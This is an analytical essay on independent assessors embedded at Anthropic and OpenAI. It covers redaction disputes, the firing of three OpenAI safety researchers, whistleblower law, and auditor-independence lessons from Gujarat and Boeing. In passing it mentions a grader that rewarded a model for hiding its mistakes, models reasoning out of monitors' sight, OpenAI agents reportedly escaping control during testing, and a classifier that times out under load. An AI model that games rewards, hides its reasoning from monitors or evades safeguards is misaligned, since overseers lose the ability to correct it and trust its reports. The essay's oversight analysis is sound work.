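METR published its study of Anthropic's research speed on 5 November, a week after finishing its work there. The study is the fullest practical test so far of a redaction right. It started before Amodei's pledge, and Anthropic treats it as separate from the October agreement. METR's investigation of Anthropic's hacking incidents is separate from both the study and the agreement. The six-person team does not appear to have published its own report by late November.

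In its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, although the true figure could be nearer 1.3 or 3 times. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR was allowed to say so, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. Readers can therefore see roughly what is missing, but can't judge whether it supports the conclusions.

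The evidence Anthropic removed matters more because it was ambiguous. METR acknowledged that much of it had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. Readers therefore have to rely on METR's judgement as well as its accuracy, whereas accuracy would have been enough for an uncontroversial table of figures. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR conceded readers have to rely on its judgement more than is ideal.

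Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its Responsible Scaling Policy, defended the cuts in a statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but argued that revealing what drove the speedup would be commercially damaging and would show other developers how to go faster, increasing the risks that worried METR. The concern about speeding up other developers is serious, but Anthropic could use it to justify the same cuts even if it cared only about its competitors, and the company was about to sell shares to the public. Anthropic could reduce the doubt by letting a second assessor read the hidden evidence and report only whether it supports METR's conclusions.

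METR disagreed with Anthropic despite the redactions. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published the same day, METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on 15 July was low. But it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research, a judgment that a company with a veto could have delayed or suppressed.

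### When a member of staff tells Apollo something

Under an unusual rule in its agreement, Apollo can't publish information from conversations with OpenAI's staff unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo may disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions.

Suppose an engineer tells Apollo that a faulty grading program rewarded a model for hiding its mistakes for two weeks, and that her team decided not to repeat the training. Apollo can look for the rewards in the training records. If it finds them, it can report them without an attestation, though OpenAI might still redact confidential details. The decision is harder to verify because it may exist only in the memories of the four people who made it, in which case Apollo would need OpenAI to confirm an embarrassing fact about itself.

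The rule keeps some information from the public, but it lets staff speak more candidly. An engineer can speculate, or complain about a rushed decision, without worrying that her words will appear in a public report, and OpenAI has less reason to coach her. Apollo can use what she tells it to decide where to look. The rule also gives Apollo a reason to seek stronger evidence, such as a record of the rewards rather than one person's memory of them.

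Apollo's rule most limits what the public can learn about why people acted as they did, because records seldom contain those explanations. In the case of the Hugging Face attack, a log could show that OpenAI's security tool raised an alarm in June, but outsiders would also want to know why the staff on call thought the test could continue. If that explanation came only from interviews, OpenAI would decide whether the public heard it.

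Apollo's right to report a refusal gives OpenAI some reason to cooperate, because an unexplained refusal looks bad. But OpenAI should refuse when an engineer has her facts wrong, and it might also refuse when she is right but the truth is awkward. Readers can't tell these cases apart unless OpenAI gives a reason, so Apollo should ask it to state whether each refused claim is false, unconfirmed or confidential.

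### The dispute over Altman's pledge

Critics objected to OpenAI's terms as soon as it announced them. An NPR story carried by Boise State Public Radio, *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), gives the fullest account of their objections. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, said the scopes were very narrow and only two of the four assessors seemed to be allowed to talk to employees. None could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee whom OpenAI has not approved contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation.

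Tomek Korbak, one of three safety employees whom OpenAI had dismissed, called Altman's promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to abandon quietly. He has a grievance against his former employer, but he also has relevant experience, as OpenAI's technical contact for the Hugging Face investigators. Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) pointed to a footnote in which OpenAI conceded that METR's work would be "less expansive" than METR had proposed. METR had written in October that an assessor would ideally have about as much access to code and infrastructure as an employee studying similar questions. (Mother Jones' parent company is suing OpenAI over copyright.)

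OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for embedded assessments, that it expects to deepen these relationships, and that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads its work on outside assurance, said OpenAI was giving assessors deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models. These points are a fair defence of the programme as a first attempt. Like the assessors, most employees cannot open every file in a company. Apollo will also see training records that outsiders have rarely seen, and a focused team may learn more from them than from months of reading Slack.

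But it doesn't show that OpenAI has kept Altman's promise. New employees may need permission to see a particular file, but they don't normally need it to talk to a colleague who stops at their desk. They also learn what to ask for by overhearing things, and an assessor who can meet only approved people and read only agreed records will miss most of that. OpenAI presents the agreements as supporting its commitments under the White House Accord, and they probably do. Mowshowitz, who welcomed the choice of assessors, noticed that the announcement did not mention Altman's stronger pledge, and hoped that OpenAI would use the pilot as a step towards it.

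Anthropic's agreement with METR comes closer to providing the access that both companies promised, because the six assessors have a general remit and staff are free to approach them. Anthropic's other partners have much less access. OpenAI also gives different assessors different terms, which Mother Jones objected to. Unequal access can be sensible when assessors are answering different questions, but different rules on whether staff may talk to them are harder to justify.

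### Protecting secrets from rivals

METR has worked inside both Anthropic and OpenAI, so each company has reason to worry that METR's staff might reveal its secrets to the other. An assessor could leak a secret by taking documents, mentioning something to a friend at a rival, or publishing too much.

Escorts and company laptops stop assessors from stealing documents but not from remembering ideas. METR (2026) tries to limit that risk by sorting what it learns into six levels of confidentiality, the strictest of which keeps information from most of its own staff. This protects the companies but makes METR less useful, since a researcher who could compare Anthropic's monitoring with OpenAI's might spot a weakness that neither company had noticed.

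Redaction protects only against leaks through publication. A right to remove "any non-public information" lets the company cut nearly the whole report, because almost everything an embedded assessor learns is non-public. A list of protected subjects, like the one in Anthropic's October agreement, protects the same secrets and gives the assessor a standard for disputing particular cuts.

Some disagreements will remain however well the companies draft their terms, because the same fact can be both a trade secret and evidence of danger. Mowshowitz notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that Anthropic's redactions in November covered METR's analysis of possible bottlenecks, the obstacles that might slow Anthropic's progress. A rival would want to know how Anthropic got round an obstacle, and so would a government trying to estimate how fast the danger is growing.

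### What six people can cover

Jacob Krell of the security firm Suzu Labs argued that "six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab". Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes his warning that METR's team would spend most of its time keeping up with the documents, and that something would always go unreviewed. He still thought the arrangement was better than none.

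Person-weeks are a better guide to each arrangement's reach than headcount. If all six of Apollo's people work full time for four months, that is about 104 person-weeks, or 26 for each of the four claims. METR's study at Anthropic took about 27 person-weeks, based on the headcount in Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). The OpenAI pilot took about six. On this measure, Apollo can give each of its narrow claims about as much attention as METR gave its single question. METR's six people at Anthropic have a much broader remit and will have to leave more of it unexamined.

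Random sampling helps a small team find common problems, since reading 300 training records is usually enough to reveal hidden cheating that occurs in 1 percent of all records. But to have the same chance of finding cheating that occurs in one record in 100,000, the team would need to read about 300,000 records. At 20 records an hour, that would take six people 2,500 hours each, well over a year of work.

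Assessors will leave much of the reading to AI models, whose mistakes have already slowed the Hugging Face investigators. A larger team could check more of the models' work, but it would first have to get to know the company.

### Growing close to the host

People who share an office for months usually come to like one another. An assessor may hear of more faults as a result, as the friendly mine inspectors did, but she may also start to see decisions as her hosts see them and so risk the capture that Ayres and Braithwaite described.

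Most of these assessors already had ties to their hosts. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* records that Apollo tested GPT-5.6 Sol for OpenAI in July. METR has worked with both companies for years. It takes no payment for its risk assessments, but companies give it free access to their models, which it also uses for other research. OpenAI reportedly considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion, and Goodfire turned it down.

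METR's record is somewhat reassuring. It criticised Anthropic's reasoning in May, was then invited to do a much larger study, and in November disagreed with Anthropic again over the warning threshold. But readers can't tell whether METR softened or left out criticisms to protect its future access. The Hugging Face investigators admitted feeling pressure to do so.

Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to bank supervision, in which regulators station permanent inspectors inside the largest banks. The daily work may well be similar, but a bank can't choose its regulator or ask it to leave. METR has no comparable legal power over Anthropic, so it has more reason than a bank inspector to stay on good terms with the company it assesses.

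Krell points out that large banks also get teams of examiners whose members rotate. METR could replace two of its six people every six months, so that nobody stayed longer than 18 months and newcomers regularly questioned odd results that everyone else had accepted. Each newcomer would need several weeks to learn the company's systems. That is workable in an arrangement with no end date, but it would use up much of Apollo's four months at OpenAI.

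## Staff who speak to outside assessors

Even assessors who stay a long time need information that only the developer's staff have. Suppose the engineer who set the classifier's time limit tells an assessor in the canteen that the classifier times out after 300 milliseconds when the servers are busy, and later sends her two lines from the server log to help find the fault. This is the help the assessor came for, but the company's security team may see that an employee has told an outsider how to get past a safeguard. If the log lines contain a customer's request, the engineer has also disclosed customer data.

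The security team's worry is reasonable, because a developer has to keep its designs from rivals and its weaknesses from attackers, and it has promised its customers privacy. But an assessor can hardly judge a safeguard without learning some of this confidential information. Whether the engineer cooperated or committed a breach therefore depends on what her managers had agreed to, and if nobody wrote the agreement down, they may later remember it differently.

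OpenAI dismissed three of its safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang, in autumn 2026, and the company and the researchers have been arguing about contacts of this kind since then.

### From the Hugging Face investigation to the dismissals

All three had worked on chain-of-thought monitoring, which aims to catch misbehaviour by reading the reasoning a model writes down before it answers. They worried that developers would adopt new designs that let models reason without writing their reasoning down. A Wall Street Journal article, carried by Hindustan Times as *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, describes what followed. In the summer, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research wrote a proposal that AI developers should all avoid such designs. Balesni posted a link to it in an OpenAI Slack channel whose two dozen members included the chief scientist,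 Jakub Pachocki. By August, Balesni and some colleagues had written a similar proposal. He says that OpenAI authorised him to speak to Greenblatt about it, and that he sent Greenblatt a copy without the company's secrets.

Greenblatt was also one of the three outsiders investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and Korbak was their technical contact at OpenAI. Korbak wrote to Greenblatt on OpenAI's Slack and on Signal, an encrypted messaging app. Mia Glaese, a vice president of research and safety, did not want the investigators to see the company's intellectual property, while Korbak feared that they would get too little access. Greenblatt was an approved investigator, but he also campaigned on model design and had publicly urged an inquiry, so permission to talk to him about one subject did not obviously extend to the others.

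On 1 September The Information, a technology news site, reported that OpenAI's model Astra used a new technique that made it more powerful but made its thinking less visible. Pachocki called the report "confused". Within weeks OpenAI opened an inquiry into the leak, and its security staff called in the three researchers, among others, and asked them to unlock their personal phones. Some of them had set their Signal messages to Greenblatt to disappear. Balesni says the security staff named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker, but Greenblatt denies being the leaker. About a week later OpenAI called the three researchers into simultaneous meetings and dismissed them. The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers Over Signal Chats* dates the dismissals to 1 October.

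### Two accounts of the same dismissals

OpenAI said the researchers had broken clear policies on sensitive information. Its statement of 9 October, which The Indian Express (2026) printed at length, said a thorough investigation had found "a significant breach of trust beyond what's outlined in the letter they published". The company denied that the dismissals were related to raising safety concerns and said it had never dismissed anyone for that. It promised to remain "extremely forgiving" of mistakes made in good faith and declined to discuss individual cases further. KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* reports that OpenAI also told NPR the three had violated policies more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside assessor. A spokeswoman later told the Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this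 was not the only reason for the dismissals.

An employer can have good reasons for saying so little. If it publishes accusations against former staff, they may sue, and it may have to reveal the information it was trying to protect.

Korbak, Wang and Balesni had given their version a day earlier in a letter to OpenAI's safety committees, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*. They denied leaking the story about Astra and argued that it had damaged their own efforts to get companies to agree on limits. They wrote that the investigation of the Hugging Face attack had no precedent and that OpenAI was developing its policies "in real time". They said Korbak had tried to follow those policies as they stood and had needed close contact with the investigators to build trust. They also said Balesni had kept his managers informed, discussed his work with board members and senior executives, and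 removed sensitive details before sharing anything.

Wang's case was different because it concerned an executive's email, not an assessor. According to the letter, the executive had given her access to their email for recruiting. When she no longer needed the access, she asked the IT department to remove it, but the department failed to do so, and the executive's messages kept appearing among her own. She opened a sensitive one by accident and told the executive within minutes.

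All three told the Journal that they never received a written explanation of what they had mishandled. Korbak wrote on X that OpenAI had told him, only verbally, that it was dismissing him for how he communicated with METR, and had not specified which messages it meant. He believes the company really dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning.

| Matter | Agreed or documented | Claimed by one side | Not publicly known |
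|---|---|---|---|
| Korbak's contact with the investigators | He was OpenAI's technical contact and used Signal as well as Slack | He says he followed the rules of the time. OpenAI says the three broke clear policies | What the messages contained, and what the rules on Signal were that summer |
| Balesni's proposal | He campaigned inside OpenAI for limits on designs that hide a model's reasoning | He says he had permission to discuss it with Greenblatt and removed secrets | How far the permission went, and what he sent |
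| Wang's access to email | She could see an executive's inbox. OpenAI says it had no problem with the access itself | She describes opening one sensitive email by accident, but says OpenAI accused her of repeated access | How many messages she opened, and what OpenAI thinks she did wrong |
| The leak | The Information published its story and OpenAI investigated | The three researchers and Greenblatt deny being the source | Who the source was |
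| The reason for the dismissals | OpenAI dismissed the three after an internal inquiry | OpenAI says they mishandled information. They say this was a pretext | The details of the further breach that OpenAI alleges |

It is suspicious that three well-known internal critics lost their jobs as a result of the inquiry. But people who campaign for outside oversight also talk to outsiders more than their colleagues do, so even honest investigators would probably have looked into Korbak and Balesni. That explanation fits Wang less well. The firings may also have been a mistake. Balesni said part of him hoped it had been a badly run investigation mixed with "paranoia and lack of sleep", according to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*.

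Nothing made public since has settled the question. The three feared that OpenAI would use their dismissal as an excuse to end its work with METR, but OpenAI signed a new, though narrow, agreement with METR on 16 November. California sued OpenAI the same day over the Hugging Face attack. The Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026) reports that the state blamed the attack on a culture that put growth before safety. Pravda.ru's *California sues OpenAI over alleged loss of control* (2026) adds that the state accuses OpenAI of discouraging staff from raising safety concerns, but the Russian site is a weak source and no court has tested the accusation.

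The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, yet answered subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. OpenAI says it has dealt constructively with the state. If the allegation about the subpoenas is true, even a government with subpoena power may learn more from a frank engineer than from a demand for documents.

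### Informal permission

OpenAI benefited a good deal from working informally during the summer. The outside investigators could start quickly, whereas they might have waited weeks for lawyers to finish a full policy on what staff could tell them. Korbak could answer a question in minutes as long as he and his managers roughly agreed on what he was allowed to say.

Once they disagreed, neither side could prove much. Korbak has not produced a written rule that allowed him to use Signal, and OpenAI has not published the policies it says he broke. Balesni remembers receiving permission, but whoever gave it may have meant to allow a narrower conversation. In August a manager could reasonably see messages to Greenblatt as part of an approved investigation. By late September the security team suspected him of leaking, and the same messages looked like evidence against the people who sent them.

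Disappearing messages made this worse. Korbak called them a "basic security best practice" in Silicon Valley, and they do improve security, because a thief can't read messages that no longer exist. But when the chats disappeared, both the researchers and OpenAI lost the best evidence of whether they had contained secrets such as model designs.

The uncertainty has also hurt OpenAI. It could have issued the same statement whether it had caught serious misconduct or invented an excuse, so staff who read it can't tell which happened. Zvi Mowshowitz similarly observed on his blog, thezvi, that OpenAI would have endorsed the letter's recommendations whether or not it meant to follow them. He thought it could restore confidence only through actions that required a sacrifice.

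A company may still prefer to be vague about why it dismissed someone, because outsiders can judge a precise reason to be a poor one. In April 2024 OpenAI dismissed another researcher, Leopold Aschenbrenner, over an alleged leak. Aschenbrenner disputed this, saying he had shared only a harmless brainstorming document with three outside researchers. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI had told Aschenbrenner exactly which action led to his dismissal, and the explanation made the company look worse.

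### Whether other staff have gone quiet

Korbak told the Journal that former colleagues had said they were now afraid to talk to third parties and to raise safety concerns. This is the most direct evidence of a chilling effect, but it is second-hand, and Korbak has a grievance and probably hears most from people who sympathise with him. Wang worries that staff will be too afraid to tell auditors what is going on, but this is a prediction. Mowshowitz quotes Pamela Mishkin and Girish Sastry, who were also highly critical of OpenAI, but both have left the company and neither claimed to have measured anything.

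Mowshowitz noted that current employees had not commented on the dismissals. They may be frightened, but they may also have followed legal advice or decided they didn't know enough to comment.

There is some evidence that OpenAI tolerated criticism before October. According to the researchers' letter, 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition that summer for slower AI development. While he still worked there, Balesni wrote publicly that AI was more than 10 percent likely to kill everyone, and Korbak wrote that he was unhappy with much of what OpenAI did but very happy to be allowed to say so. But all of this came before the dismissals, so it doesn't show what staff have done since. An employee who feels free to criticise the company on social media may also still be nervous about answering an assessor's question about a training run.

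The evidence from hospitals and nursing homes makes some chilling effect plausible, and a simple calculation shows that even a small risk could produce one. Suppose an engineer would lose $2 million in shares if OpenAI dismissed her, and she thinks there is a 1 percent chance that a frank answer to an assessor would lead to that. The answer would cost her $20,000 on average and earn her nothing. If a clear rule reduced the chance to one in 10,000, the average cost would fall to $200, and she would probably talk. An unclear rule can therefore lead people who have no intention of breaking it to withhold even permitted answers, because they can't tell what it forbids.

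Assessors such as METR or Apollo could measure the effect better than anyone has so far by counting the employees who approach them unprompted and publishing the number every few months. They would need to start soon, and because nobody published a count from before October, they could only show changes from now on.

### From non-disparagement terms to whistleblower laws

OpenAI's staff already had reason to fear losing their shares if they criticised the company. When Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher, was leaving OpenAI in 2024, he refused to sign a non-disparagement agreement that would have barred him from criticising the company for life. By refusing, he risked nearly $2 million in shares he had already earned, according to *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026). OpenAI backed down after press coverage. In June 2024, 13 current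 and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter complaining that broad confidentiality agreements also stopped them from voicing their concerns.

A non-disparagement agreement can forbid criticism that reveals no secrets, whereas a confidentiality agreement protects secrets even when important criticism depends on them. After OpenAI gave up non-disparagement agreements, Kokotajlo could call the company reckless without losing his shares, but an engineer still needed the company's permission to describe a confidential design to an outsider.

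Whistleblower laws can override confidentiality agreements, but only for reports on certain subjects to certain recipients. California's SB 53, the state's safety law for advanced AI, protects warnings about dangers that could kill or injure more than 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Sayidali and colleagues think this threshold is too high. As enacted in 2025, the law also protects reports that a developer has violated SB 53 itself. In both cases the employee has to report to the state attorney general, a federal authority, or someone inside the company with the power to act, so the law doesn't protect reports to outside assessors such as METR and Apollo.

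Congress has not passed a federal equivalent. Senator Chuck Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 and tried in late September 2026 to pass it by unanimous consent, a procedure that any senator can block. Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) described it as still pending on 5 November. The bill would protect current and former employees and contractors who report violations of federal law, security gaps that could let someone steal AI technology, or a company's failure to deal with a specific danger to the public. They would need only to reasonably believe they were right, and would have six years to bring a claim.

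Grassley and Senator Chris Coons also proposed nearly identical protections in June as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as must-pass. In the House, a draft by Lori Trahan and Jay Obernolte would protect whistleblowers and require independent safety audits, but Semafor's *Washington weighs new bipartisan AI proposal* reports that it would also override state laws on model development for three years. Depending on its final wording, the draft could replace a state protection for AI staff in California with a federal one.

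The federal bill would fill a gap in current law. Sayidali and colleagues imagine an employee who foresaw the escape of OpenAI's agents and warned a government body. It is unclear whether current law would protect that employee, because the main federal whistleblower statute covers only government staff, and most state laws protect only reports that somebody has broken the law. But the bill, as Grassley introduced it, mainly concerns reports to government, Congress and people inside the company.

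| Protection | Status in November 2026 | What it covers | Does it cover speech to a private assessor? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | In force | Warnings of catastrophic danger, and reports that a developer has broken the Act | No |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | Pending in Congress | Reports of security gaps, violations of federal law and specific dangers to the public | Probably not |
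| OpenAI's public assurance | A statement the company can change | Raising safety concerns | Only if OpenAI agrees that the speaker handled sensitive information properly |
| Anthropic's instruction on METR | In force since October | Sharing information with METR, apart from listed categories such as model architectures | Yes, but only to METR |

Developers have also published policies on reporting concerns. OpenAI released one in 2024 that offers internal channels and forbids retaliation. In its scaling policy that year, Anthropic promised to let staff report breaches of the policy anonymously, and not to use non-disparagement terms to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. These policies suit an employee who has decided to report a problem, but an engineer answering an assessor's questions usually isn't accusing anyone and needs to know in advance what she may say. Anthropic's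 instruction on METR comes much closer to meeting that need.

If Korbak and his colleagues went to court in California, the case might depend on which of their conversations had led to the dismissals. SB 53 might protect a warning to OpenAI's own executives that a new design could lead to catastrophe, but it would not protect the same warning sent to Greenblatt. Proving which conversations led to the dismissals would be difficult, as it often is. In January OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said it had dismissed her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues point out that almost nobody could prove retaliation from facts like these.

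### What written rules would have settled

Korbak's case depends partly on how he communicated. If OpenAI had named the channels that staff and investigators were to use, perhaps a shared Slack workspace for messages and one telephone line for urgent calls, it would have been easy to decide whether using Signal broke the rules. Whether the breach deserved dismissal would have been harder to decide, because arranging a meeting on the wrong app does much less harm than describing a model's design there.

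OpenAI would have needed a log to tell these apart. The approved channel could have kept every message for a year, encrypted so that neither side could read the log alone. When the security team suspected a leak, it and METR could have opened Korbak's messages together and searched them for anything about Astra's design. Finding nothing would not have proved that he never spoke to anyone elsewhere, but it would have removed most of the suspicion about his work with the investigators.

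Balesni's dispute is mostly about content, so a list of protected secrets would have helped him more. From an entry for "model architectures", he would have known that his proposal came close to a protected secret, but not whether he had removed enough, because a proposal to avoid certain designs can hint that the company is considering them. For borderline cases, OpenAI could have named someone to rule within two days and kept the exact version that person approved. Comparing that version with what Balesni sent Greenblatt would have largely settled whether he had permission to send it.

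Ordinary computer records might have settled Wang's case, though no rule about assessors would have. The mail system could show how many of the executive's messages she opened and how long each stayed on her screen, and the IT department's records could show when she asked it to remove her access. OpenAI may well have checked both, and if so, it could have shown her the results.

An appeal would have given all three a chance to answer. OpenAI would have had to state in writing which rule it thought each of them had broken, when, and with what information. Somebody outside their chain of managers, such as a member of the board's safety committee or an arbitrator whom both sides accepted, could then have read the evidence and heard from METR. OpenAI says it keeps employment matters private, and it could still have done so, since a written notice to Korbak would not have made anything public.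 The reviewer could then have stated publicly, in one sentence, whether the evidence supported the dismissal. If OpenAI's case is as strong as it claims, that finding would have helped its reputation more than its long statement did.

These rules would also have drawbacks. An engineer who knows that someone may read her messages next year will choose her words more carefully, but assessors need people who speculate and complain. A company can also use a named channel to slow assessors' access to staff. Apollo's duty to involve OpenAI before talking to unapproved staff is clearer than anything Korbak had to work with, but it will probably discourage an engineer who wants to complain about her own managers.

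A developer could reduce both problems by offering two channels, a logged one for technical details and a private one for safety concerns. Any employee could use the private channel to raise a concern with an assessor, as long as they left out anything on the list of secrets. The assessor would record only that a conversation had taken place. Some people would abuse the private channel to leak designs, but they can already do that on their own phones.

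OpenAI could have adopted a simple version of these rules in July without waiting for a finished policy. One page listing the approved channels, the protected subjects and a person to ask would have been enough to start, provided that OpenAI dated each revision and judged each message by the version in force when it was sent.

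## Who pays and chooses the auditor

Clear rules on speaking to assessors do little good if the assessors would rather not hear bad news. When a board hires an outside firm to retest a classifier that an engineer says blocks 98 percent of attack requests, the directors have to trust the firm instead of the engineer. If the firm reports 97 percent, it may have written 1,000 difficult requests and seen 970 of them blocked. It could also have sent only 50 easy requests, or made up a figure close to the engineer's without running a test.

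The board gains from the retest if the firm is competent and has less reason than the engineer to want a good result. That depends on who chose the firm, who pays it, and what it hopes to get from the developer in the future.

### How assessors come to depend on developers

A fee does little by itself to bias an audit. If the developer pays $1 million in advance whatever the result, the auditor doesn't need to write a favorable report to earn it. But if the auditor hopes to be rehired at the same fee for each of the next four years, a harsh report puts $4 million at risk, while a false pass costs it money only if somebody finds out. Other developers can also see which auditors are strict and hire someone else.

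Some auditors also sell their clients other services. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, an accounting firm that earned millions in consulting fees from Enron, the energy company whose accounts it audited. Andersen ignored signs of fraud at Enron, which later collapsed.

An assessor that takes no money from a developer still depends on it for access to its models. NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio five business days to test its Astra model before release, but gave it four. According to AEF-1, a voluntary standard that several assessors have adopted, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, told NPR that the companies "have all the bargaining power". A developer that disliked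 an assessor's last report could limit the next test to two days and cite the launch schedule, without banning the assessor outright.

Personal ties are harder to control by contract. Koivula and Tlaie point out that some assessors come from AI companies and may still own shares they can't yet sell, and that others may later take jobs at companies they have assessed. Friendship also matters in a small field. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, an essay by a critic of this kind of testing, describes AI safety as a "social cluster" and counts METR, Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute among the cluster's most notable testers. An assessor from such a cluster may have to judge a former colleague's work. She might go easy on him, or share his assumptions and miss the same problems.

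### Auditing polluters in Gujarat

The best evidence on how much these ties distort audits, and whether anyone can loosen them, comes from factories in Gujarat, a state in western India. Since 1996 Gujarat has required heavily polluting plants to hire an auditor, who measures their pollution three times a year and reports to the state regulator. The regulator certified each audit team every two years, limited it to 15 plants a year, and could strike off auditors who filed false reports. No audit firm could audit the same plant for more than three years running. But a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000 rupees, and plants and auditors both said that a report could cost as little as 10,000 to 15,000 (roughly $200 to $300), so some auditors can't have taken all the measurements.

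Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, worked with the regulator on a two-year experiment with 473 plants. About half went on hiring their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers changed four things:

- They assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to accept.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat 45,000 rupees. Plants in the other group paid about 24,000 on average.
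- Engineers from independent colleges went back unannounced to recheck a random 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
- In the second year, the more accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

In the group that kept the old system, auditors reported 93 percent of plants as within the legal limit for particles in their smoke, and 73 percent as only just within it. The engineers took their own readings and found 59 percent of the plants over the limit. Across all pollutants, auditors wrongly reported about 29 in every 100 readings as legal. Under the new system, that number fell by about 80 percent, to between five and six.

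Under the old rules, a clean report from an auditor was weak evidence that a plant met the limit. The engineers found about 56 of every 100 readings within the limit, while the auditors reported about 85. If the auditors never reported a compliant reading as over the limit, about a third of their clean readings were false. Under the new rules, with the same actual pollution, that share would be about 9 percent.

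In the second year, 15 of the 34 audit firms worked in both groups, and the same firm tended to report higher pollution at the plants under the new rules than at its other plants, so the new system did not work simply by attracting better people. Duflo and colleagues mention research by Max Bazerman and others, who argue that auditors are psychologically unable to stay impartial once they are deeply involved in a client's interests. But the firms in Gujarat evidently could become much more truthful when they had a financial reason to.

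The plants responded by cutting average pollution by 0.21 standard deviations, a unit that reflects how widely readings vary. J-PAL's *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution* puts the reduction at 28 percent for air and water pollutants, although Duflo and colleagues found a statistically clear fall only for water. Nearly all of the improvement came from the dirtiest plants, and the share of readings within the limit hardly changed. This is probably because honest audits changed behaviour where the regulator was likely to act on them. The regulator threatened closure or cut off utilities in over 70 percent of cases where a plant exceeded the limit more than tenfold, but in fewer than 10 percent of cases where a plant exceeded it by less than 50 percent.

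Duflo and colleagues tested the four changes as a package, so they can't say how much each contributed. Reported pollution jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests that the bonus helped. An earlier draft, Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2012), contains a simple model of why the other parts need each other. Let V be an auditor's future business, which it loses if the regulator catches it lying, and s the chance of being caught. Let N be the extra business that a reputation for leniency brings. The smallest premium the auditor will accept for a false report is then

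sV − N.

If V is 100, N is 10 and s is 0.05 (invented values), the premium is −5, so a false report costs the plant less than a true one. If rechecks raise s to 0.2, the premium becomes 10, and a plant facing a fine of 8 would rather accept an honest report than pay the premium, or clean up if that costs less than 8. Random assignment reduces N because auditors can't win clients by being lenient.

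Gujarat later adopted much of the scheme. According to 3ie, which supported the study, rules dated January 2015 provided for random allocation of auditors, fixed fees and rechecks by academic auditors. Duflo and colleagues caution that the effects might fade over time, for example if the people doing the rechecks began to collude with the auditors.

The finding about incentives should apply to AI better than the method of repeat measurements and assignment by lottery. A second engineer can measure the same chimney ten days later, and a second assessor can rerun classifier tests if the developer has kept the version that was tested. But nobody can check a judgement that the risk of a model deceiving its developer is "low" by repeating a measurement. A lottery also requires a large pool of auditors with similar skills. Gujarat had dozens of such firms, whereas AI has a handful of developers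 and not many more assessors able to examine them.

### Boeing employees who act for the regulator

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) goes much further in trusting the people it regulates. It delegates a large part of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft to Boeing employees, who decide on the FAA's behalf whether a design meets its rules. These employees know the aircraft better than any outsider, and the FAA doesn't have the staff to do all the work itself, but Boeing pays their salaries.

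Two crashes of Boeing's 737 MAX, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people after a new automatic system, acting on a faulty sensor reading, repeatedly pushed the nose down. Some Boeing employees represented the regulator, the FAA, and had a legal duty to it, but Boeing decided on their careers. Boeing surveyed these employees in 2016. Of those who answered, 39 percent had felt undue pressure, and 29 percent worried about the consequences of reporting it. The US House transportation committee cited the survey in its final report of September 2020. It also found that some of these employees had raised safety concerns inside Boeing without passing them on to the FAA.

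Congress responded in 2020 with a law that forbade Boeing to interfere with these employees and ordered an expert review. In February 2024, the review panel issued 27 findings and 53 recommendations. It acknowledged that Boeing's reorganisation of the unit had given managers fewer chances to retaliate, but warned that they could still do so through pay and layoff rankings.

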